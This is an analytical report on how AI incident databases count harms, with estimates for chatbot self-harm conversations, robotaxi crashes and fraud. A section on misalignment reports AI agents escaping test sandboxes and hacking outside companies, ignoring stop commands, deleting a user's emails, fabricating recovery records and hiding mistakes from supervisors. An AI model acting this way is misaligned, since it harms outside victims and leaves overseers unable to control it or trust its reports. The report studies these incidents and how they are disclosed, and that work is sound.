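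Database counts are a lower bound only if somebody has checked the entries. In the search for chatbot self-harm cases described earlier, the lower bound is the three individual cases left in the AIM after checking, not the 77 unchecked matches. The allegations also have to be true, and the databases include some that no court has tested.

A lower bound can also be too low to be very useful. An official learns very little from knowing that at least 21 deepfake investment scams occurred in 2025 if thousands of people complained to the FBI. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that, at current levels of reporting, the lower bound usually has little effect on their own estimates of harm. A lower bound is more useful when people disagree about whether a harm happens at all. Lipps's arrest alone establishes that a false match can put an innocent person in jail for months, however many similar arrests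 went unreported.

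## Do rising counts mean that AI is doing more harm?

The AIID recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Until 2022 the yearly total had stayed under 100, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by a Stanford University institute. These totals don't show that AI systems became 55% more dangerous, or even that they did 55% more harm. A count of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

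reported incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

Exposure is how often people or systems are in situations where the harm could occur, such as the number of miles robotaxis drive. Harm per exposure is how often harm results, such as the number of crashes per million miles. The share reported is the fraction of those harms that pass all six filters and become entries. Duplicate entries raise this share and could in principle push it above 100%.

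Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts mix up all three. The invented example below starts with a database of 50 incidents of a given kind and shows four different reasons the count could double.

| Scenario | Uses of the system | Harms per million uses | Actual harms | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| More use | 200 million | 10 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
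| A more dangerous system | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| More press coverage | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Much more use of a safer system | 400 million | 5 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell a more dangerous system from one that has become twice as safe.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Exposure to AI grew very fast. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady within each year, the average for 2025 was about 2.6 times the average for 2024. The AIID's total grew much less, so recorded incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about 40%.

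This comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's user numbers are a poor measure of how much people use robotaxis or facial recognition. The share of harms that gets reported has probably changed too. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. But harms such as invented legal citations become less newsworthy as they become common, which lowers the share reported. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

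The totals also keep changing. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) reported an early count of 346 AIID incidents for 2025. Stanford's later figure was 362. At least 37 of the 148 entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 are dated 2025, which would bring that year's total to about 400. The most recent year in any chart is therefore likely to be incomplete, and a flat or falling final bar may mean only that the editors have not yet added all of that year's incidents.

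### Incidents as a share of AI news

One way to allow for growing press interest is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI news. In February 2026, the OECD stated on the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had "gone down as a share of all AI news". The AIM then held about 13,660 incidents and hazards. By early December it held about 19,530, and the same sentence was still on the page.

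Coverage of AI incidents grew more slowly than other AI news, so its share of all AI coverage fell. If the press had only become more interested in AI in general, that share would have stayed the same. This is some evidence against the idea that harm is growing faster than everything else about AI, but it is weak because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

The denominator is the roughly 1,000 AI-tagged news events that the AIM processes each day, including investments, product launches and political speeches. Suppose the press covers 500 AI events a day, of which 20, or 4%, are incidents. If a stock market boom then doubles the total to 1,000 while incidents rise to 30, the share falls to 3% even though the number of incidents has risen by half. Neither figure accounts for how many people used an AI system.

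The numerator also has problems. In December 2026, the AIM labelled a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit as a hazard, partly because of possible space debris. On the same day, it added two entries that both appear to cover one breach of Canadian government networks. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024, partway through the series. In February, the OECD called the AIM a monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources", but it now describes the AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor". The newer description fits the news share better, because the share mainly measures what journalists write about.

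### The chatbot and self-harm case

A better denominator is the number of occasions on which a particular harm could occur. Mengesha and colleagues borrow this idea from epidemiology, where researchers also work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. They first pose a precise question, specifying the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period. In their main example, they compare 2024 with 2025. The subjects are conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harmful event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them.

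The raw counts overstate the number of individual cases. Matches rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the AIM, but the check described above left only six individual cases for 2025 in the AIID and three in the AIM. The same check left one AIM case for 2024. The rest of the AIID's matches for 2025 were composite narratives and three reports of safety tests in which researchers had deliberately prompted harmful answers.

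Composite narratives distort estimates of the scale of harm even more than they distort counts of entries. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations each AIID entry represented. The estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase comes from two composite narratives, one based on OpenAI's statement about its own users.

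Since very few such conversations ever reach a newspaper, Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the totals from other sources:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users and scaled the number up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services. They then took the 18% or so of users who live in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
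2. They multiplied these numbers by 0.15%, the share of weekly users whose conversations, according to OpenAI, contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Over a whole year, this came to about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate how often a chatbot responds badly in such conversations: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

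| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AIM | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Matches in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Individual cases in the AIM | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful conversations per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

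By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations grew by about two-thirds, while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the AIM's matches would have concluded that the problem had grown nearly tenfold.

The figure of 4 million counts conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, and most of them probably did not end in an injury. OpenAI also ran its tests on conversations it considered challenging, so the rate of bad responses in ordinary conversations may well be lower than 60%. This affects the trend less if the tests overstate the rate by a similar amount in both years.

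### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues sort such results into four trajectories, according to whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring, in case safeguards fail |
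| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the present strategy |

A question is labeled "unclassifiable" if the evidence does not show which way one of the two trends is going. The labels do not show how large a harm is, and a harm labeled "mitigating" can still hurt more people every year, as in the chatbot case. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise reading each label alongside the underlying estimates.

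They classify the chatbot case as mitigating, with medium confidence. To express their uncertainty, they assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then draw thousands of combinations of values from these ranges and classify each one. Of these combinations, 58.6% are mitigating, 31.6% are unclassifiable and 9.8% are escalating.

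Most of the 31.6% comes from a deliberate penalty that moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend, so it is not the chance that the risk stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell by more than about 5%, and about a 14% chance that it rose by that much.

These percentages depend on error ranges that Mengesha and colleagues only roughly estimated. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the rate of bad responses. If the estimated number of users is 20% too high, both estimates are 20% too high and the rate of bad responses does not change. The conclusion therefore depends much more on OpenAI's tests than on the user numbers.

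### What would overturn the result?

The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, applies to every month of both years.
- Users of other chatbots raise suicide and self-harm as often as ChatGPT's users do.
- Other companies' chatbots respond as well or as badly as ChatGPT, and improved at the same time.
- OpenAI's test results reflect how its models behave in real conversations.
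- The 60% rate also applies to early 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test results.

The risk per conversation would have stayed the same only if there had been 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million, or about 1.3 million in 2024 instead of 2.4 million. The third assumption alone is unlikely to cause an error that large. ChatGPT's share of users had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025, but even if every other chatbot had kept responding badly 60% of the time, the overall rate would still have dropped from 0.60 to roughly 0.43.

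The last two assumptions are weaker. Models tend to behave worse in long conversations, and the best-known suicide cases often involved thousands of messages. If the improvement in OpenAI's tests did not carry over to real use at all, the rate would not have fallen. If the models of early 2024 were much safer than GPT-4o, the rate could have risen. OpenAI could largely settle both questions by publishing how often its models responded badly in real conversations each month.

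Risk can also rise for one group without showing in the average. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use companion chatbots that developers design to be engaging and agreeable. Character.AI, the largest of these services, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. OpenAI's tests don't measure how Character.AI's characters respond, so a separate estimate for teenagers could show escalating risk.

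Comparing whole years hides changes within them. The estimate's inputs imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, nearly 150,000 in July 2025, and 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly number ended slightly below where it started, even though the total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a spike and its reversal appear as a steady trend under their method.

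### A firmer case: self-driving cars

The method works better when neither the incident count nor the measure of use depends on press coverage. For self-driving cars, Mengesha and colleagues use mandatory US crash reports, whose number nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reports per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the simulation gives a 91% weight to "mitigating".

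The mileage for 2025 is the weakest part of this estimate. No published total covers the whole year, so Mengesha and colleagues scaled up from Waymo's announced mileage, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the 68% estimate would lower the total mileage and raise the rate to about 7.5, which is still well below the 2024 rate.

Neither rate shows whether the cars make roads safer, because neither accounts for the crashes human drivers would have had on the same journeys.

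### Why the method fails for misuse

Sometimes the method fails only because nobody has collected the data. For example, Mengesha and colleagues don't classify wrongful arrests that follow facial recognition matches, because most police searches go uncounted. A law requiring police to publish their searches could provide the missing data.

Rates of harm are harder to calculate for misuse, because there is no count of attempts to divide the incidents by. Robotaxi companies log their miles and chatbot companies count their users, but fraudsters and hackers do not report how many people they try to attack. Their targets mostly do not report failed attempts either, since a person who hangs up on a cloned voice has little reason to call the police.

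Selective reporting can badly distort a rate, as data on cyberattacks against large financial firms show. In Verizon's figures for the year to October 2025, about 96% of the recorded security incidents at these firms were confirmed data breaches. This is more likely to be because firms deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach than because attackers almost always succeed.

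Even the number of successful attacks is uncertain. Verizon's count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while recorded breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall at large firms mainly to noise and changes in which organisations supplied data. They conclude that nobody can tell from public sources whether AI-enabled attacks on these firms became more or less successful.

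For deepfake investment scams, the answer depends on what the count is divided by. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud, with or without AI, rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, barely changed, so the risk per person seems to have risen by about half. The count could also be divided by the number of people scammers approached, but nobody knows that number. Mengesha and colleagues think that attempts probably grew faster than losses, in which case each attempt became less likely to succeed. The same complaints could therefore support a claim that the danger is growing or that people are getting better at spotting scams.

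This is a serious limitation, because misuse is the largest category in the AIID and its share has been growing. It may also be the category for which a rate is least useful, since people don't choose how often a fraudster calls them the way they choose how often to use a chatbot. If AI lets a gang make ten times as many calls and the success rate halves, the gang will have five times as many victims. For harms that have become common, such as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from online platforms. A fraud survey could count victims without data on how many calls the gangs made, although many victims wouldn't know whether the voice on the phone was real.

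## Do the databases record AI systems acting against their developers' intentions?

Both the AIID and the AIM contain such events, including the most serious ones that became public in 2026, but neither has a category that reliably collects them. In a misalignment incident, an AI system pursues its task or goals in ways its developers did not intend or permit. This differs from misuse, where a person wants the harm, and from most errors, because the system may be doing its task very well by means its developers would have forbidden.

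### Which category would hold them?

The closest category is MIT's subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, for example because training rewarded them for something other than what the designers wanted.

At most eight of the 988 entries with MIT labels in the AI Incident Database, or less than 1%, belong to subdomain 7.1. The database's page on these labels gives counts for only the five largest subdomains, which do not include 7.1. But 253 of the 261 entries in domain 7 belong to subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, so the other four subdomains, including 7.1, have eight entries between them.

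Those labels probably date from early 2025, before the best-known cases. Even then, the low count did not show that such events were rare, because the software must choose one subdomain for each incident. When an agent deletes a company's data, news reports seldom reveal whether it misunderstood its task or ignored a rule, and "Lack of capability" seems to fit either way. A break-in by an AI agent could also go under subdomain 7.2 (dangerous capabilities, such as hacking) or 4.2 (cyberattacks).

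The databases also contain few incidents from before a product's release, when developers test their models most intensively. These incidents make up no more than a few percent of the total in any year, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The most prominent misalignment incidents of 2026 happened during tests, and some involved models that the public could not use.

### Three cases from the summer of 2026

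In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that its public models or datasets had been tampered with.

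In an investigation published in August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI attributed it to its own models. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It considers this the most severe case of its kind it has found.

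OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look through its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three break-ins at outside organisations, and the company added a fourth in September:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and opened a database containing several hundred rows of its data.
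- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before automated defences removed it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system in January 2026.

The fourth case shows how easily a developer can overlook such an event. Anthropic used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while assembling material for METR.

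How far these four cases count as misalignment is debatable. Anthropic had told the models in the first three that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing firm had set up the machines wrongly. According to a Wired article, stored as the AI Incident Database's *Report 7690* (2026), the models mostly mistook real companies for part of the exercise. But Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real, whereas the research model stopped when it found similar evidence. The faulty setup explains how both models reached real companies, but not why only one stopped. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, although it found no attempt at concealment.

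In the third case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one security challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious involved an agent that tried to slip harmful code into open-source software and invented online identities to win approval for it. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, published a report, and identified no resulting harm.

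A victim, a developer and a government tester each published the first account of one of the three cases, and the press reported on the cases afterwards.

### How the AIID and the AIM entered them

The AIID has one entry for the Hugging Face attack, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), with 12 reports. Each of Anthropic's four cases has its own entry, starting with the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) on Opus 4.7. The UK test has one entry for all 19 actions, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026). An attack by some 700 agents therefore counts the same as a break-in by one model. Counting reports is no better, because the editors attached the same Wired article to three of the Anthropic entries.

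The pages for these entries show no labels from the database's taxonomies, and the standard fields don't record whether the developer intended what its system did. The Hugging Face entry lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and, together with Hugging Face, a harmed party.

The AIM has at least six entries that cover these events, several of them more than once:

- 25 July: OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026).
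- 28 July: OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), on the same attack.
- 30 July: OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), on Anthropic's first three cases.
- 5 August: OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), on the UK test together with other cases involving Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.
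- 10 August: OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), on cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot.
- 1 September: OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), on Anthropic's three cases again.

The software classed the first two entries as incidents with economic and reputational harm, but added harm to human or fundamental rights only to the second. Its explanation for the second attributes the break-in to the system's "malfunction or misuse" and names the system as ChatGPT. Neither description is very accurate, since OpenAI says that an internal research model was the main driver and that nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face. Someone browsing the AIM by type of harm would find the attack among ordinary hacks and frauds, so searching for company and model names works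 much better.

### Cases from ordinary use

Some agents have also acted against instructions outside laboratories. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes how it ignored her repeated commands to stop until she physically intervened. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1673*, a developer asked a Gemini 3.5 coding agent to fix a login problem. The agent reportedly made sweeping changes nobody had requested, took a website down for 33 minutes, and generated false records of the recovery.

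These cases resemble the PocketOS deletion, which could count as either an error or misalignment. The false recovery records suggest misalignment, but a model can also produce false text without aiming to deceive. Either way, a user who believed the records might never have reported the incident accurately. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

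This is one reason to doubt that news-based databases can track scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that current incident monitoring does not track it effectively. They propose searching openly available material for signs of scheming in real use, because laboratory tests may provoke behaviour that would not occur elsewhere. This search should reveal more cases than the news does, but only those that somebody noticed.

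METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mainly on what developers publish. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misalignment, and cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

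In September 2026, the news site Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which advanced models had behaved problematically by bypassing safeguards, escaping test environments, setting up message boards or trying to avoid monitoring. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm. The count came from unnamed sources, who expected it to grow.

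In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) asked about the episodes that "most" leaves out. The question is fair, because even 1% of 20,000 episodes would be 200 harmful events, but the public record doesn't contain an answer. OpenAI told Axios that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

Tens of thousands means at least 20,000, which is more than 12 times the 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker. It is also slightly more than the AIM's total of incidents and hazards on every subject by early December. But these comparisons are weak evidence of how much the databases miss, for three reasons.

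First, a single AIID entry can cover many episodes. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and the UK test involved ten runs, which makes about 710 episodes if each agent and each run counts separately, but the AIID records them in two entries. Second, many of the episodes failed or did no harm, so they would not meet the database's definition of an incident. Third, in some of the tests the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. For instance, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but the company had designed the task so that a model could solve it only by escaping.

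The number of tests also matters. Mills's sources said companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a company did 500,000 runs and its models misbehaved in 4% of them, it would have 20,000 episodes.

### OpenAI's reporting scheme

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the omission the day after the researchers published their findings, and promised a framework for reporting misalignment.

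The framework followed on 16 September, along with six new cases from the previous six months, all involving systems still under development. According to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes from the people supervising them. Wheatley describes the framework as a way for users to report misalignment, but Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe it as a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company.

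A news-based database would otherwise miss events like these six cases, because no outsider could see them. But the scheme is voluntary, and later disclosures were still slow. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It then emailed a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to reveal that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

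### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
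- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's law, known as SB 53, instead uses the term "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
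- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind requires no actual harm, but it excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, which both take effect at the beginning of 2027, use essentially the same definition but set a 72-hour deadline.

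Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. The table applies both definitions to the 2026 cases, as if New York's law had already been in force.

| Event | EU "serious incident" | California and New York "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Disputed | Probably not: no injury, and no clear deception of OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four cases | Disputed, for the same reasons | Probably not: no injury or concealment |
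| UK AISI's test | Probably not: no harm identified | Probably not: the agents deceived outsiders |
| Agents that hid mistakes from OpenAI's staff | Probably not, unless serious harm followed | Only if catastrophic risk materially increased |

It is still unclear whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

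The UK test shows another gap. The American laws place the duty on developers, but in that test a government body ran the agents and saw what they did. Developers may not know about such an event until the tester tells them.

Even a reportable incident might not reach the databases, since the EU authorities need not publish the reports they receive. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and provides for only an anonymised annual summary. A database editor could learn from the summary that incidents had occurred, but usually not enough to write an entry on any of them.

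### How much should companies disclose?

The events of July are the best argument for wider disclosure. Anthropic's incidents dated back to January, but the company found the first three only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and the fourth because it was preparing to share transcripts with an outside investigator. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the affected organisations might still not know that Claude had been in their systems. Victims have an especially strong claim to prompt notice, since they may need to change passwords or check their own customers' data.

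Wider reporting would also let others learn from failures that did no harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely record near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, while other executives and researchers have limited confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour. Regular figures on near misses would help to settle that disagreement before another serious incident occurs.

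The main practical objection is that a regulator that received a separate report on each of 20,000 episodes would struggle to find the few that mattered, particularly if many came from tests designed to make models misbehave. Detailed transcripts can contain users' private information, and an account of how an agent escaped may help somebody else exploit the same weakness. Early accounts can also be wrong. OpenAI at first misunderstood the nature of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's first count was one too low.

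Disclosure can also penalise the companies that search most thoroughly. A developer that searches 141,000 transcripts and reports four break-ins gets worse press than one that never searches. This is a serious problem for voluntary schemes, but less so for a rule that requires every large developer to search in the same way.

These objections mostly concern publishing everything at once. They don't justify waiting a month to tell a victim, because a company can do that privately. For the many harmless episodes, companies could publish totals by type of behaviour, along with the number of runs and whether each test was meant to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 already does some of this. Such totals would be of limited use to the AIID, which needs specific events, but readers could use them to calculate how often each type of behaviour occurs, which they can't do from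 news reports.

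## Does a record of ordinary harms argue against preparing for unfamiliar ones?

Break-ins by AI agents are a tiny part of a record filled with deepfake scams, invented citations and wrongful arrests. A government with a limited budget might reasonably ask why it should prepare for AI systems that defy their developers, or for attacks that nobody has yet carried out, when familiar harms already have so many victims. The argument has three premises:

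1. Most recorded harm from AI is misuse, error or bias.
2. Harms that were frequent in the past will be frequent in the future.
3. Effort should go first to the most frequent harms.

If all three are true, misuse, error and bias should come first, and harms with few or no entries should wait.

### Why the argument is attractive

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best reasons to expect continuity with the past. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, because AI methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a larger part of many jobs. If they are right, the harms of the next few years should mostly resemble those of the last few, and institutions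 will have time to notice new ones.

Most computer break-ins use simple methods, such as a stolen password, a deceptive email or a known flaw the victim has not patched. A hospital that prepares for exotic attacks by foreign spies while its staff reuse passwords has its priorities wrong. Similarly, a bank that lets employees transfer millions on the basis of a video call has more urgent problems than rogue AI.

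Other reasons to put present harms first don't depend on counting them. Their victims need help now, and a regulator can check whether fraud losses fall after a new rule. Laws against hypothetical harms are harder to design and may themselves do damage. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, sets out the downsides of measures such as restricting what AI companies can release. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against early laws on AI catastrophes does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, labour displacement or environmental damage.

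In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". They recommend resilience, the capacity to adapt to impacts that nobody foresaw, for potentially catastrophic risks as well as diffuse ones. The argument that the incident record makes such preparation unnecessary is therefore based on their picture of gradual change but relies more on prediction than they do.

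### What the record leaves out

Misuse, error and bias make up most of the record, but that is weaker evidence about harm in general, because an event has to pass six filters to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues identify four main problems with raw incident counts, one of which is treating missing data as an absence of harm.

The gaps in the databases also include everyday harms that are spread thinly over many people, so they don't only support the case for worrying about unfamiliar risks. Labour displacement and environmental damage, two of the present harms on the Jotwell reviewer's list, belong to the smallest domain in the MIT tracker. A government that ranked harms by number of entries would put both near the bottom. The databases are therefore a poor basis even for a policy that puts present harms first.

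### What can zero entries establish?

Suppose that none of the 1,498 incidents in Giudici and colleagues' copy of the tracker is a biological attack carried out with help from AI. That would be only weak evidence that such attacks are too rare to matter, as a short calculation shows.

Let *p* be the true share of such attacks among all AI incidents, and suppose the entries are a perfect random sample. Each entry then has a 1 − *p* chance of being something else, so the chance that all 1,498 are something else is (1 − *p*)^1498. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/1,498, or 0.2%. If the true share were larger, a record this long with no attacks would be surprising. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three": after *n* cases without an event, the 95% upper confidence limit on its share is about 3/*n*.

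At 300 entries a year, a 0.2% share for biological attacks would mean three attacks every five years. That would be terrible, although the same number of fake advertisements for eyedrops would hardly matter.

The databases are also far from a random sample. If a kind of harm is less likely than others to become an entry, its true share can be higher and still leave no trace:

| Chance of becoming an entry, compared with other harms | Largest true share compatible with no entries |
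|---|---|
| The same | 0.2% |
| One-tenth | 2% |
| One-hundredth | 17% |

An attack that killed many people would make the news, but investigators might never learn that the attackers had used a chatbot. A model that quietly falsifies results inside a company is much more likely to belong in the last row.

Waiting for more data would not solve the problem. By the same rule, showing by counting alone that an event happens less than once a century would take about 300 years without one. The true rate would also have to stay constant throughout, which is hardly plausible for a technology that changes every few months.

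### Do past harms predict future ones?

The AIID's early record was a limited guide to later incidents. In Wei and Zhou's sample of incidents up to 2021, discrimination was far more common than malicious use, so a government that set its priorities by that sample would have spent very little on deepfake fraud. Within a few years, misuse was the largest category. The earlier and later categories are not strictly comparable, but the change is too big for different definitions to explain.

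Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that fraud is one of the oldest crimes, and that anyone who knew its history could have guessed that fraudsters would use voice cloning. This is a good point, but the useful record in 2021 would have been that of fraud rather than that of AI incidents, so whether the past is a useful guide depends on which part of it people consult.

For some risks, the databases may contain no relevant incidents. Few systems in the older entries could plan a long task, write their own code and use a password they had found along the way. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is sound, since either steady or sudden change could follow a slow start, but for the same reason a slow start is not evidence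 that sudden change is coming.

AI use is also growing, so even a failure that stays just as rare per use will happen more often. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025 (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*).

### Frequency and loss

The effort a harm deserves depends on how often it happens multiplied by the loss each time, so even a perfect forecast of frequency would not be enough to decide which harm deserves the most.

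In an invented example, AI-assisted frauds happen 200 times a year and cost $1 million each, or $200 million a year. An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure happens once a century and costs $100 billion, which averages $1 billion a year. The attack is 20,000 times rarer than the frauds but costs five times as much per year on average.

The comparison with computer security fails for the same reason. In June 2017, Russian military hackers spread a program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It wiped computers at companies around the world, and the US government put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya might add no more to a count of break-ins than a single stolen password.

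### The Texas City refinery

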